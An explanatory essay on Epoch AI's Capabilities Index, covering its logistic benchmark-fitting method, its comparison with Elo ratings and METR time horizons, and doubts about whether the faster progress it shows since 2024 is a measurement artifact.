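The closest relative of an Elo curve for general AI ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They treat each benchmark, or standard test, somewhat like an opponent. If C is a model's capability, D a benchmark's difficulty and α its slope, the model's predicted score is

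score = 1/(1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

Ho and colleagues fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Older and newer models are rarely tested on the same benchmarks, but overlapping benchmarks connect them, as intermediate opponents connect players on a rating ladder. As with Elo, the zero and the unit are arbitrary, and Epoch AI now fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

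The slope α is the main difference from Elo. A model one unit above a benchmark's difficulty scores 73% if α is 1 and 95% if α is 3. The same gain in capability therefore changes the log-odds by different amounts on different tests, whereas a given Elo gain changes them by the same amount against every opponent.

Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. These lines plot scores against time, and compute, data and software all improved over the same period, so the slope can't show the return on any one of them.

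Ho and colleagues admit that the units are hard to interpret and suggest two ways to give them meaning. One is to compare gains with a familiar jump, such as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The other uses the time horizon, a measure from the evaluator METR: the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. They find that

time horizon = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

fits the data fairly well, with an R² of 0.85. If that relationship still holds, about 4.5 points on the current index correspond to a doubling of the time horizon. The index rises in a line while the time horizon rises exponentially, which is the relationship between Elo and strength again.

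The choice between them greatly affects how large an advance looks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 5 points higher on the index than Opus 4.5, which is about four months of progress at the recent rate. Its time horizon was 719 minutes, compared with 293 for Opus 4.5. This one update added 426 minutes, more than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

Time horizons are the sort of exponentially rising metric that Thorstad asked for. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* suggests that the exponential rise may be due more to how people work than to how AI improves. The time a person needs grows steeply as a task gets harder for them. On tasks from METR's codebase, its own engineers were about ten times as fast as the outsiders it timed, but few people would call them ten times as capable. If ability in general works this way, the logarithm of the time horizon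 is the more sensible scale for models too, although time may still be what an employer pays for.

The index has weaknesses that Elo studies of stored programs can avoid. It uses one number to describe each model, but Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. They also think the hardest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because nearly all models score close to zero on them. A rating based on games against an opponent that almost always wins is unreliable for the same reason.

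The essay raises a more serious doubt about the faster progress since 2024. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as a wave of new maths and coding benchmarks, whose slopes are about 1.5 times as steep as those of the older ones. If the fit underestimates the newer slopes, it exaggerates the gains of models tested on those benchmarks. The fitting procedure pulls all slopes towards zero, and without that pull the newer slopes are about twice as steep as the older ones. If measured gains shrank in the same proportion, 14 points a year would become about 10.5, still well above 6. This calculation is rough, and benchmarks whose scores don't follow the logistic curve could add further errors.

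Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% at about the same time. The essay replies that METR's tasks join an easier set to a harder one near the same point, so the two measures may share an artifact. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* concludes that several measures clearly accelerated, but cautions that the acceleration may not extend to tasks where correct answers are harder to verify. It also says that too few benchmarks cover a wide enough range of models, which limits the analysis. A single test that was neither too hard for the models of 2023 nor too easy for those of 2026 would let researchers compare them directly, without joining one scale to another.
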